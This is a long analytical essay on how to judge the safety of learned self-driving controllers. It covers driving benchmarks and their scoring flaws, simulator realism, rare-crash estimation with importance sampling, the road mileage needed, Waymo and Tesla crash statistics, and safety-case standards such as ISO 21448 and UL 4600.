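Bench2Drive runs 220 short routes in CARLA. For each route, the driving score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35.

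The highest score is 97.71, from *ROSE-Drive* (2026), which adds a layer of software to an existing planner called AutoMoT. This is slightly higher than the 97.0 that Löwens and colleagues list for LEAD's expert driver, a program with privileged information from the simulator. A planner that drove 210 routes without fault and hit a pedestrian on each of the other ten would also average 97.7, so I would want to see the list of infractions before drawing any conclusion about safety from the score.

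Small differences between the top scores are mostly noise. The planner in *MOVER* (2026) averaged 96.52 over three training runs, with a spread of 0.65, while the planner it builds on has a published score of 96.34. The benchmark version affects scores far more. On one set of held-out routes, AutoMoT alone scored 97.63 under version 0.0.3 and 87.16 under 0.0.4.

Some secondary measures are misleading. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mainly measures how long the car stands still. Across eight planners, the correlation between the two was 0.97. Their corrected version, which splits the drive by distance instead of time, reduced the correlation to 0.06.

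High scores also depend on familiar situations. In *Expand-and-Prune*, Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues (2026) raised the BridgeDrive planner's driving score on Bench2Drive to 96.5. On Fail2Drive, the improved planner completed 98% of the ordinary routes without an infraction, but only 78% of those with unfamiliar conditions.

| Benchmark | What the test does | Highest score | What it leaves out |
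|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | Scores one four-second plan from real images | 95.6 | Reactions of other road users, recovery from mistakes |
| NAVSIM v2, hard set | Adds artificial views from shifted positions, with reactive traffic | 57.1 | Long drives on which errors accumulate |
| Bench2Drive | Drives 220 short routes in CARLA | 97.7 | Real images and real road users |
| Fail2Drive | Adds unfamiliar conditions to CARLA routes | 90.3 | Real images and real road users |
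| HUGSIM | Drives through scenes rebuilt from recordings | 46.7 | Situations unlike the recordings |

DriveSTA-Scale has the record score on both NAVSIM v1 (95.6) and HUGSIM (46.7). The benchmarks use different scales, so the gap does not measure lost skill. But the planner completed only 56% of the average HUGSIM route, so a near-perfect score on NAVSIM's four-second plans clearly does not show that a planner can complete a drive.

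NAVSIM may at least be useful for ranking planners. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between its score and the Bench2Drive driving score. Of the four single predictors they tested, progress was the best (0.83) and collision avoidance the worst (0.45). The main exception was SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, which ranked third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of the protocol used for these scores reports slow driving separately.

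The correlation also depends heavily on which planners are included. The eight did not include DrivoR, for which Löwens and colleagues report 93.7 on NAVSIM and 61.0 on Bench2Drive. Adding it lowers the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.58. The Bench2Drive score comes from a reimplementation, which DrivoR's original developers might have tuned better, but a correlation that one planner can weaken this much can't support a claim about safety.

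A closed-loop test can reveal differences between planners with and without live cameras that an open-loop test misses. RealEngine is a simulator that rebuilds NAVSIM scenes and can insert extra road users into them. In its open-loop test, Löwens and colleagues' planner, which drives from memory without live cameras, scored 87.1, and the camera-based one scored 86.6. In closed loop, the scores were 72.3 and 88.2, and with inserted road users they fell to 28.1 and 53.8. These tests are small, with 14 scenes and 21 safety tests.

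A useful closed-loop test has to include road users who force the car to change its plan. In a version of HUGSIM built from 12 mostly straight routes, where little happened, the planner driving from memory scored 32.2, close to the camera-based planner's 36.4.

Real recordings and closed-loop tests are hard to combine. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway roadworks, contains both real and simulated drives, but planners can drive in closed loop only in the simulated ones. Those closed-loop tests revealed a trade-off between safety and progress, which replaying a recording cannot show because the recording fixes how far the car gets. Waymo's WOD-E2E benchmark selects real situations that, as Sural and Rajkumar note, make up less than 0.03% of driving. It compares plans with trajectories that human raters preferred, but the car never follows those plans.

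### Object lists and camera images

A modular car's planner takes a list of road users as input. Fifty road users with six numbers each, for position, heading, speed and size, come to 300 numbers, which a computer can update much faster than real time. Engineers can therefore test the planner in millions of situations without rendering images.

This shortcut leaves out perception. If the list is always correct, the simulation doesn't test how the planner responds to a missed pedestrian or a van that appears two metres too far away. Engineers can add such errors deliberately, but they must first measure how often the real detector makes them and whether the errors occur together, as they would in fog.

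Engineers can't feed a list of simulated objects into a network that goes directly from pixels to steering, so the simulator has to produce everything the cameras would record from the car's new position after every action. In Elluswamy's example, seven five-megapixel colour cameras deliver 105 million values per frame. Any error in those values, even one a person would not notice, can change how the car drives.

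### Three ways to produce the images

A game-engine simulator such as CARLA draws the street from artist-built 3D models. Testers control the whole scene and know the exact position of every object, so they can repeat a left turn with a van arriving half a second later. Surfaces are typically too clean, the same few vehicles and pedestrians recur, light and sensor noise are simplified, and traffic follows scripts. Developers usually deal with the artificial look by training the network on simulated images. Bench2Drive supplies CARLA recordings for this purpose, so its scores apply to networks trained for CARLA, not to the networks that would drive on a road.

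A reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. The most common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a very large number of coloured, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded images. The software can then render the street from positions where the recording car never was. Near the original path, these views can closely match the real street, but if the simulated car swerves three metres, blurs or holes appear because the software has to show surfaces that no camera recorded. Shadows and weather also stay as they were recorded. Moving road users are difficult to reconstruct because the recording rarely covers all sides of them. A separate model also has to simulate how they react.

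That weakness makes it harder to test whether a controller can recover from a mistake. The controller gets good images while it drives well and stays near the recorded path, but the images get worse when a mistake takes it off that path.

A generative world model is a network that predicts the next images from the previous ones and the car's action. It can produce situations that nobody has recorded and no artist has built. Its errors are harder to notice because the images usually look convincing. A van that passes behind a lorry may come out a different length or not reappear. The model has also learned mostly from drives that ended safely, so its oncoming drivers may brake in time whenever the car turns too early.

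Guan and colleagues warn that a world model can produce plausible scenes while missing unusual road users or the effects of the car's own actions. They want developers to validate the images and the behaviour separately. One simple check is to start two runs from the same moment, braking in one and continuing in the other. If a stopped lorry ahead grows equally fast in both, the model's predictions don't account for the braking, even if the lorry looks realistic.

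### Searching for the likeliest crash

Random simulated driving is mostly uneventful, so testers look for failures deliberately. In adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a search algorithm controls the vehicle's surroundings and chooses disturbances, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. Reinforcement learning rewards the algorithm for causing a crash and penalises it for using unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable way for the vehicle to fail.

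If the disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, … has a penalty of

½ Σ(*a*ᵢ/σ)²

The search might find two ways to make the car hit a pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian makes a single lunge of 4σ, which has a penalty of 4²/2 = 8. In the other, the pedestrian speeds up by 1.5σ four times in a row, which has a penalty of 4 × 1.5²/2 = 4.5. The second sequence is about 33 times (e³·⁵) as likely, so engineers should look at it first.

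The penalty keeps the search away from absurd crashes, such as a pedestrian who sprints into the side of a passing car. The method finds examples of crashes but does not estimate the crash rate. If it finds none, the car may be safe or the search may have been poor.

### Counting rare crashes

Suppose testers want to estimate the probability *p* that a drive of half a minute ends in a crash. If they simulate *n* random drives and count the crashes, the relative standard error of the estimate is

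√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

For an error of 10%, *np* has to be 100, so the simulation has to produce about 100 crashes. With *p* = 10⁻⁶, that requires 10⁸ drives, or about 95 years of simulated driving. If the simulator renders camera images in real time, this takes 35 days on 1,000 machines, and the developer has to start again after any software update that might affect the result.

Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting for it. If *f*(*x*) is the real probability of a situation *x* and *g*(*x*) its probability in the simulator, each crash counts as

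*w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)

instead of one, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by *n*.

Suppose crashes happen only when the car ahead brakes very hard. This occurs in one drive in 10,000, and the controller then crashes one time in 100, so *p* is 10⁻⁶. Testers make the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs. A run then ends in a crash with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.5 = 0.0002. The average weighted result is still 0.005 × 0.0002 = 10⁻⁶, but the relative error is √(199/*n*), which falls to 10% after 19,900 runs instead of 100 million.

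The saving depends on knowing what causes the crashes. Suppose the controller also crashes in one drive in a million when nobody brakes, because glare hides a stopped lorry. The true probability is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Roughly 10,000 of the 19,900 runs contain no hard braking, so the chance of seeing a glare crash is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the testers would report 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10%. If a glare crash did occur, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about 50 times the true value. This limitation is serious for a new learned controller, because that is when engineers know least about what causes crashes.

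In real traffic, several vehicles act at every moment, not just one braking car, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all their changed actions. Over hundreds of steps, these products can vary so much between runs that a few runs dominate the estimate.

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues found a way around this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). In their simulator, the surrounding vehicles follow a model of normal human driving nearly all the time. A trained network makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely only at critical moments, so most steps have a weight of one. The researchers also removed the uneventful moments from the network's training data, because it learned almost nothing about crashes from them. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, which would reduce the 10⁸ drives to between 1,000 and 100,000.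 They also tried the method with a real car on test tracks among virtual traffic.

A refinement by Jingxuan Yang and others in the same research group uses control variates. It takes a quantity that rises and falls with the crash result and has a known average, then estimates only the difference between the two. If their correlation is ρ, the variance shrinks to 1 − ρ² of its former value, so a correlation of 0.95 would cut the number of runs to about a tenth. The method calculates the best correction after the tests, using the tested car's own results, so it can partly make up for a poor initial guess about that car's weaknesses.

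These methods choose the movements of road users. For an end-to-end controller, the simulator must also turn each movement into images, which adds glare, dirt and fog to the variables to sample. The real probabilities of these conditions are much harder to obtain than those of braking or changing lanes, and nobody can calculate the weights without them.

### Checking the simulator against the street

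More runs cannot correct an inaccurate simulator. Suppose one real drive in 100,000 includes an oncoming driver who speeds up during the left turn and hits the car, while simulated drivers always give way. If all other crashes together have a probability of 10⁻⁶ per drive, the true crash probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. After 10⁸ simulated runs, the testers' estimate would have a standard error of only 10%, but it would be about one-eleventh of the true value.

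To check a simulator against the real car, developers compare paired runs. They drive a manoeuvre with the real car, rebuild it in the simulator with the same starting position, traffic and software, and let the controller drive again. Then they compare outcomes, such as whether the car braked, when it braked and how close it came to a pedestrian. A high overall rate of agreement can hide the simulator's failure to reproduce rare errors. If the real car fails in four of 100 manoeuvres and the simulated car fails in none, the outcomes match 96% of the time even though the simulator reproduced none of the failures.

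Simulated images that look right to people can still be inadequate for testing, because networks can react to details that people ignore, as Ghalan and colleagues found with their first fog formula. A better test gives the controller a real image and a simulated image of the same moment and compares the two planned trajectories. The differences matter most in frames with a pedestrian or a red light, and averaging over many frames can easily hide them.

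In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested their small car's two driving systems in pure simulation, in two set-ups that combined real and virtual parts, and on a real track. Some failures occurred in one setting but not in another. Mixed reality, in which the real car drives while virtual obstacles appear in its sensor data, came closer to real perception than the simulated camera did. This is the right kind of comparison, but driving a model car on an indoor track is very different from driving in city traffic.

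NAVSIM v2 allows a rough check of rendered images, although its designers didn't intend it as one. A version of DriveSTA-Scale without the final refinement scored 96.4 for lane keeping on real images and 61.1 on artificial views from shifted positions, a drop of 35 points. The rule-based PDM-Closed, which uses no images, also dropped 25 points, from 99.3 to 74.2, so most of the loss probably comes from the awkward starting positions. The remaining ten points or so could come from flawed images or from a learned planner's weakness at recovering, and these results don't show how much each contributes.

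For full-sized vehicles, the best-known figure comes from Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks. In March 2025, it announced that its simulator had reached 99.7% realism, based on comparisons between real trucks and their simulated twins. That is impressive for ordinary driving, but a single percentage is not enough to tell how well the two agree in the few seconds before a crash. A simulator could be wrong in all of those seconds and still be right 99.7% of the time.

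Paired data from real and simulated drives are scarcest for near misses with pedestrians, because nobody can ethically repeat one with a real person. Track tests with soft dummies can partly fill this gap by showing whether the real and simulated cars brake alike for a figure that crosses at a set speed. They can't show whether the cars also respond alike to a pedestrian who hesitates, turns back or looks up from a phone.

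## How much driving on real roads would be enough?

Driving on public roads tests a car with real pedestrians and real camera images. But serious crashes are so rare that a car can drive a very long way without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

### A clean record

Suppose a car has λ fatal crashes per kilometre on average, and that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate. The probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is exp(−λ*n*). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability is 5%:

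exp(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which earlier limited what two drives in Hong Kong could show about positioning.

Ghalan and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner for a motorway on which human drivers have one fatal crash per 662 million km. To show that a car does no worse, its developers would need to drive it about 2 billion km (3 × 662 million) without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars averaging 100 km/h day and night would take almost 23 years to cover that distance.

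A good car could easily fail this test. A car as safe as human drivers would average three fatal crashes over that distance and have only a 5% chance of none. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and even one ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. The test can continue after one fatal crash, but the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the required distance grows to 3.1 billion km.

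Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even more driving. Wachenfeld and Winner put the distance at 6.62 billion km, over which human drivers would have ten fatal crashes on average. A car twice as safe would have about five. Human drivers would have five or fewer by chance about 7% of the time, close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The distance grows quickly as the improvement gets smaller. Suppose the car's true rate is a fraction *r* of the human rate, and human drivers would have *m* fatal crashes over the test distance. The car then has (1 − *r*)*m* fewer crashes on average, and this difference has to exceed about 1.645√*m* to stand out from chance. Hence

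*m* ≈ 2.7/(1 − *r*)²

which gives the car only an even chance of passing. For a car that is 20% safer, *m* is about 68, or 45 billion km on this motorway. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made a similar calculation for American roads in general, where deaths are more frequent. It arrived at about 5 billion miles (8 billion km) for a 20% improvement, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The car would be involved in about 43 deaths over that distance, compared with 54 for human drivers. Evidence of this kind can therefore only come from cars that are already in widespread use.

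### Counting more frequent events

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a test that counts injuries needs much less driving. Waymo publishes human crash rates for the city streets where its robotaxis operate. The table applies the rule of three to these rates and to the nationwide death rate that RAND used.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Distance without such an event |
|---|---|---|
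| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 1.3 million km |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 3 million km |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 23 million km |
| Death | 0.011 | 440 million km |

Inferring death rates from injury rates assumes that the two fall together. They may not, because an automated car changes the mix of crashes. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. If a controller prevented many minor collisions in town but failed to detect pedestrians on dark, fast roads, its injury rate could fall while its death rate rose.

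Near-misses are even more frequent. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, part of its application for approval in Europe, reports 74 to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events with its supervised FSD software than in Teslas that people drive themselves. This is a good sign if the car detects every emergency. But if glare hides a pedestrian from the cameras and the emergency braking relies on the same cameras, a near-miss won't trigger the braking and won't be counted.

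### Using what engineers already know

The rule of three ignores everything engineers learned about the car before it reached the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use that knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a complete probability distribution for the crash rate, and a distribution chosen for convenience can be optimistic without anyone noticing. The conservative version needs only a limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some target. It then uses the distribution that fits that statement and gives the least favourable conclusion.

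As a simple example, suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the car's fatal crash rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, the car either has exactly a tenth of the human rate or is only just worse than human drivers, because a clean record then does the least to distinguish the two. If the car drives *m* times the average human distance between fatal crashes without having one, the odds that it is the safer kind are

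θ/(1 − θ) × exp(−0.1*m*)/exp(−*m*) = θ/(1 − θ) × exp(0.9*m*)

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs *m* = 0.83, or about 550 million km on the motorway, whereas the rule of three requires 2 billion km. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 2.2 billion km.

The saving therefore depends on justifying the 90%, which is difficult for a learned controller because proofs, simulation and redundancy calculations all have limits. Prior knowledge also doesn't always shorten the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* compares the methods after 43 deaths, and the conservative one requires more miles than RAND's calculation because it removes optimistic assumptions about the crash rate.

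### Does old mileage count after retraining?

All of these calculations assume that the driving system never changes, but developers keep retraining the network, and new weights can alter the car's behaviour in situations where nobody intended a change. Distance driven with the old weights is evidence about the new ones only to the extent that the two versions drive alike.

This can be written as a bound:

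λ(new) ≤ λ(old) + δ

Here δ is the new version's rate of fatal crashes in situations the old version would have handled safely. The old version's mileage bounds only the first term. If developers try to bound δ through road driving alone, the rule of three applies to it as well, and they have to start accumulating miles again after each update.

Regression testing is a cheaper way to look for such crashes. Developers run both versions through the same recorded or simulated situations and compare the results for each one. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 situations, and the new one fixes 50 of those failures but introduces 40 others. The total falls to 90, but engineers still have 40 new failures to explain. Something similar happened in Rao and colleagues' NAVSIM experiment, where both the average score and the number of complete failures rose.

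Developers can also run the new network in the background while the old one, or a person, drives. They then examine the moments when the new network would have acted differently. These disagreements are much more common than crashes, so they accumulate quickly. But this is an open-loop test, so it cannot reveal errors that compound.

Little public evidence shows how well these methods catch dangerous changes. Waymo says it evaluates every new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria before release, but its published crash rates mostly pool all versions because smaller samples would make the results less certain. Waymo notes that researchers studying features such as automatic emergency braking routinely pool data this way, even across manufacturers.

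Pooling miles across software versions is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of a fleet, but it can hide a bad update. Waymo's vehicles have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million miles. If the latest version had three times that rate and had driven 5 million miles, the pooled rate would rise only to 0.69.

Zhao and colleagues instead looked for a trend across software updates. They applied reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagements, occasions when a human test driver took over from Waymo's software. In one common model, the expected number of failures in the first *t* kilometres is *at*ᵇ. If *b* is below 1, failures become rarer as developers fix the software. With *b* = 0.5, for example, a car that had 100 disengagements in its first million kilometres would have another 100 over the next three million.

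Such a forecast assumes that future updates will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if a developer replaces several modules with one network. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. A cautious test driver intervenes in many situations that the software would have handled, and a company can reduce the count by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

An update can also change where people use the software. Highways made up 73% of miles driven with FSD in early 2024 and 63% in 2025, a shift Tesla attributes to version 13, released at the end of 2024. The later miles were therefore driven with different software and in harder conditions.

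A statistician could count each mile driven before the network was retrained as a fraction of a mile driven afterward. At one tenth, Waymo's 271 million miles would count as 27 million, enough to support a claim about serious injuries but far too few for one about deaths. There is no established way to work out the right fraction.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has the strongest road record of any driverless fleet. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, roughly 183 compared with 1,024. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% lower, about three compared with 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, that reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if the benchmark is right.

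The Waymo count comes from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and includes crashes that were other people's fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to reflect where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

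The comparison counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to humans'. For example, if two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

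The benchmark still does not adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re addressed the age of the cars in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, independently analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's, which is good support for Waymo's result.

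The results by city are less uniform. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer in San Francisco, but it counts only injury crashes and uses a different benchmark. IIHS researchers also had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes in which any company's automation was driving on a public road.

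IIHS is more critical of the federal data than of Waymo. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the other companies.

A camera-only controller without an HD map could be as safe as Waymo's cars, but it would need its own record to show this. Waymo's record is not evidence for it, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps, a separate check on each trajectory, and remote staff who can advise the car in unclear situations. Any of these may have prevented crashes, and the published data are not enough to tell how many. Even for Waymo's own cars, the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo considers its mileage too limited, and there are too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

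A controller can also have a low average crash rate despite a serious weakness. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. These incidents would therefore not have raised its crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways.

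US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in a June letter to collect data on such incidents, including sudden stops, traffic violations and cars that block emergency vehicles (Senator Markey's office, 2026). For example, they cited a report that five Waymo cars obstructed first responders during a shooting.

### Tesla's supervised miles

According to Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, its cars have driven more than 10.5 billion km with FSD. That is well above Wachenfeld and Winner's 6.62 billion km, but it doesn't settle the question, because the driving was spread over many software versions and a human was supervising throughout. Electrek reports that Elon Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of data, having earlier said 6 billion.

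Tesla's headline figure is one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. The two rates cover different kinds of crashes, so they do not show that FSD is eight times as safe. Tesla counts FSD collisions mainly by airbag deployments, but bases the American average on crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, which can happen without airbags going off. Tesla argues that tow-away crashes are the closest match in the government data, whereas the senators say that a separate category for airbag crashes was available.

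The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. Safety researcher Philip Koopman recommends comparing FSD with newer Teslas that people drive themselves (*New Tesla FSD safety data*). On highways, that comparison reduced FSD's advantage in Tesla's November 2025 figures from 5.9 times to 1.8 times. Even old Teslas without active safety features do better than the American average, with one major collision per 855,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). That suggests Tesla's figures and the national ones differ in their drivers, roads or crash definitions as well as their technology.

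FSD can appear safer than human drivers just because a larger share of its miles are on highways, where crashes are less frequent. In 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD miles in North America but only 46% of the miles that people drove themselves in Teslas with active safety features. Suppose FSD and human drivers were equally safe on every road, with one crash per million miles on highways and three elsewhere, roughly the ratio in Tesla's data. FSD would average 1.74 crashes per million miles and human drivers 2.09, so FSD would appear 17% safer.

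Tesla deals with this by comparing FSD with human driving on each type of road. FSD has 69% fewer major collisions on main roads, 50% fewer on busier town streets and 40% fewer on minor local roads. These comparisons are much better than the headline figure, but Tesla concedes that they do not account for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers switch FSD off in glare or heavy rain, or it switches itself off, the hardest miles count as human driving.

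Tesla's European results show that statistics cannot correct for this. EVWire (2026) reports no highway collisions in 41.9 million km driven with FSD from April to July 2026, compared with 88 in 429.3 million km driven manually. By the rule of three, the FSD rate is at most about one collision per 14 million km, while the human rate is one per 4.9 million km. At the human rate, the chance of no collisions over the FSD distance would be about one in 5,000. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but easier roads, better weather or attentive drivers could.

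Human supervision is the biggest obstacle to using these figures for a driverless car. If drivers prevented 99 of every 100 major collisions the software would otherwise have caused, one collision per 5.3 million miles would mean one per 53,000 miles without a driver. If they prevented 9 of every 10, it would mean one per 530,000 miles. Tesla's collision rates are compatible with either assumption, so they cannot show how the software would perform alone.

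Even the count of supervised crashes depends on when the driver took over. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the software was active in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman notes that drivers can take longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. He also knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the damage was too severe. A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault, which is a concern with the nine crashes in poor visibility that NHTSA is investigating.

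Raw crash counts can mislead in the opposite direction. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a monthly record of 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. But FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, so the number of crashes would rise even if the software were improving. Outsiders also cannot easily examine individual crashes, because the federal records are redacted (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

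### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla's robotaxis without a safety monitor provide the most relevant evidence for a camera-based controller, but there is much less of it. In July 2026, Tesla announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if this meant no injuries, it would be weak evidence, because an average human driver would have a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, based on Waymo's human benchmark for Austin of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles.

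Tesla's driverless fleet had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company. By its count, NHTSA's records include 24 driverless crashes: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The newsletter mentions one that led to hospital treatment. If that was the only injury crash, the true injury-crash rate could be anywhere from far below Waymo's 0.67 per million miles to about four times that figure.

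With numbers this small, the definition of a crash matters a great deal. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September report from Dallas that NHTSA lists as a crash with a minor injury and hospitalisation. The car had driven over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab service. Four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and both injury crashes happened during high-speed tests with a driver.

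Some of the robotaxi crashes happened while a person was driving remotely. Motorhead found five such reports, three of them since Tesla began removing safety monitors in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the remote operator took over. Tesla still reported all five with its automated system "verified engaged". Neither counting them as software crashes nor leaving them out is accurate, because a person was driving but the network had needed remote help.

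## How is the evidence assembled into a safety case?

A safety case sets out how different results together support a decision to let a car drive in a particular place. These results might include a million kilometres driven without an injury, a simulator score and a proof about steering in fog, each of which supports a different statement about the car. The safety case should also record how its argument could fail, which is especially important when engineers can't trace how the controller produces its outputs.

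### From evidence to a claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument as the rule that links the evidence to the claim. For the left turn, the claim might be that the car stops at a red light. The evidence might be 10,000 recorded approaches to red lights at which the network planned to stop. The argument is that if those approaches are as varied as the ones the network will meet, it will also stop at the next red light.

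A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail even though the evidence is accurate. A strong defeater here is that the car may already have been braking when most of the recordings began, as in the Bosch experiment. Ten thousand more recordings of the same kind would not resolve this, so engineers would have to let the car approach at a steady speed and turn the light red late.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes defeaters a formal part of the safety case. Developers have to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists the five steps that an argument may use: making an abstract claim specific, replacing it with an equivalent one, splitting it up, calculating, and attaching evidence. A step may also need a side claim to justify it. For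 example, splitting "the left turn is safe" into claims about the signal, the oncoming van and the pedestrian needs a side claim that these cover everything that can go wrong. A cyclist overtaking on the left would defeat that side claim.

### What the standards assume

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a memory error that makes the steering command jump. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorous the design and testing must be. Engineers then assign requirements to specific hardware and software. They can also split a high-ASIL requirement between redundant parts with lower ASILs, which *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes as ASIL decomposition.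 The parts have to be independent, so two outputs of one network would not qualify.

ISO 21448 covers harm that a car causes when nothing is broken. If low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera, every part may be working as designed. Low sun is then a triggering condition, a situation that exposes a weakness in the design. Developers have to look for such conditions, deal with the ones they find, and argue that the unknown ones are unlikely to cause harm. Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps* that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for that remaining risk. ISO 21448 suits an end-to-end controller better than ISO 26262 does, because testers can find triggering conditions by observing the whole car. But developers who then try to trace the weakness to a sensor or an algorithm and repair it there are again assuming separate components.

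ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI, including its training data and monitoring. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the AI's requirements partly from the safety requirements already allocated to the AI system. Werling and colleagues object that this skips the difficult step of first converting the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI. They argue that the two older standards do not make this conversion possible for cars that drive themselves until they ask a human to take over.

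UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and drafted under the lead of Philip Koopman, is built around the safety case. It contains long lists of topics that a case should address, and it requires an independent assessment. Developers also have to choose safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are in use. The standard sets no threshold for how safe the car must be. A developer can argue from the behaviour of the whole car, but the standard lists perception, prediction and planning as separate topics, so a developer using a single network still has to explain how it covers all three.

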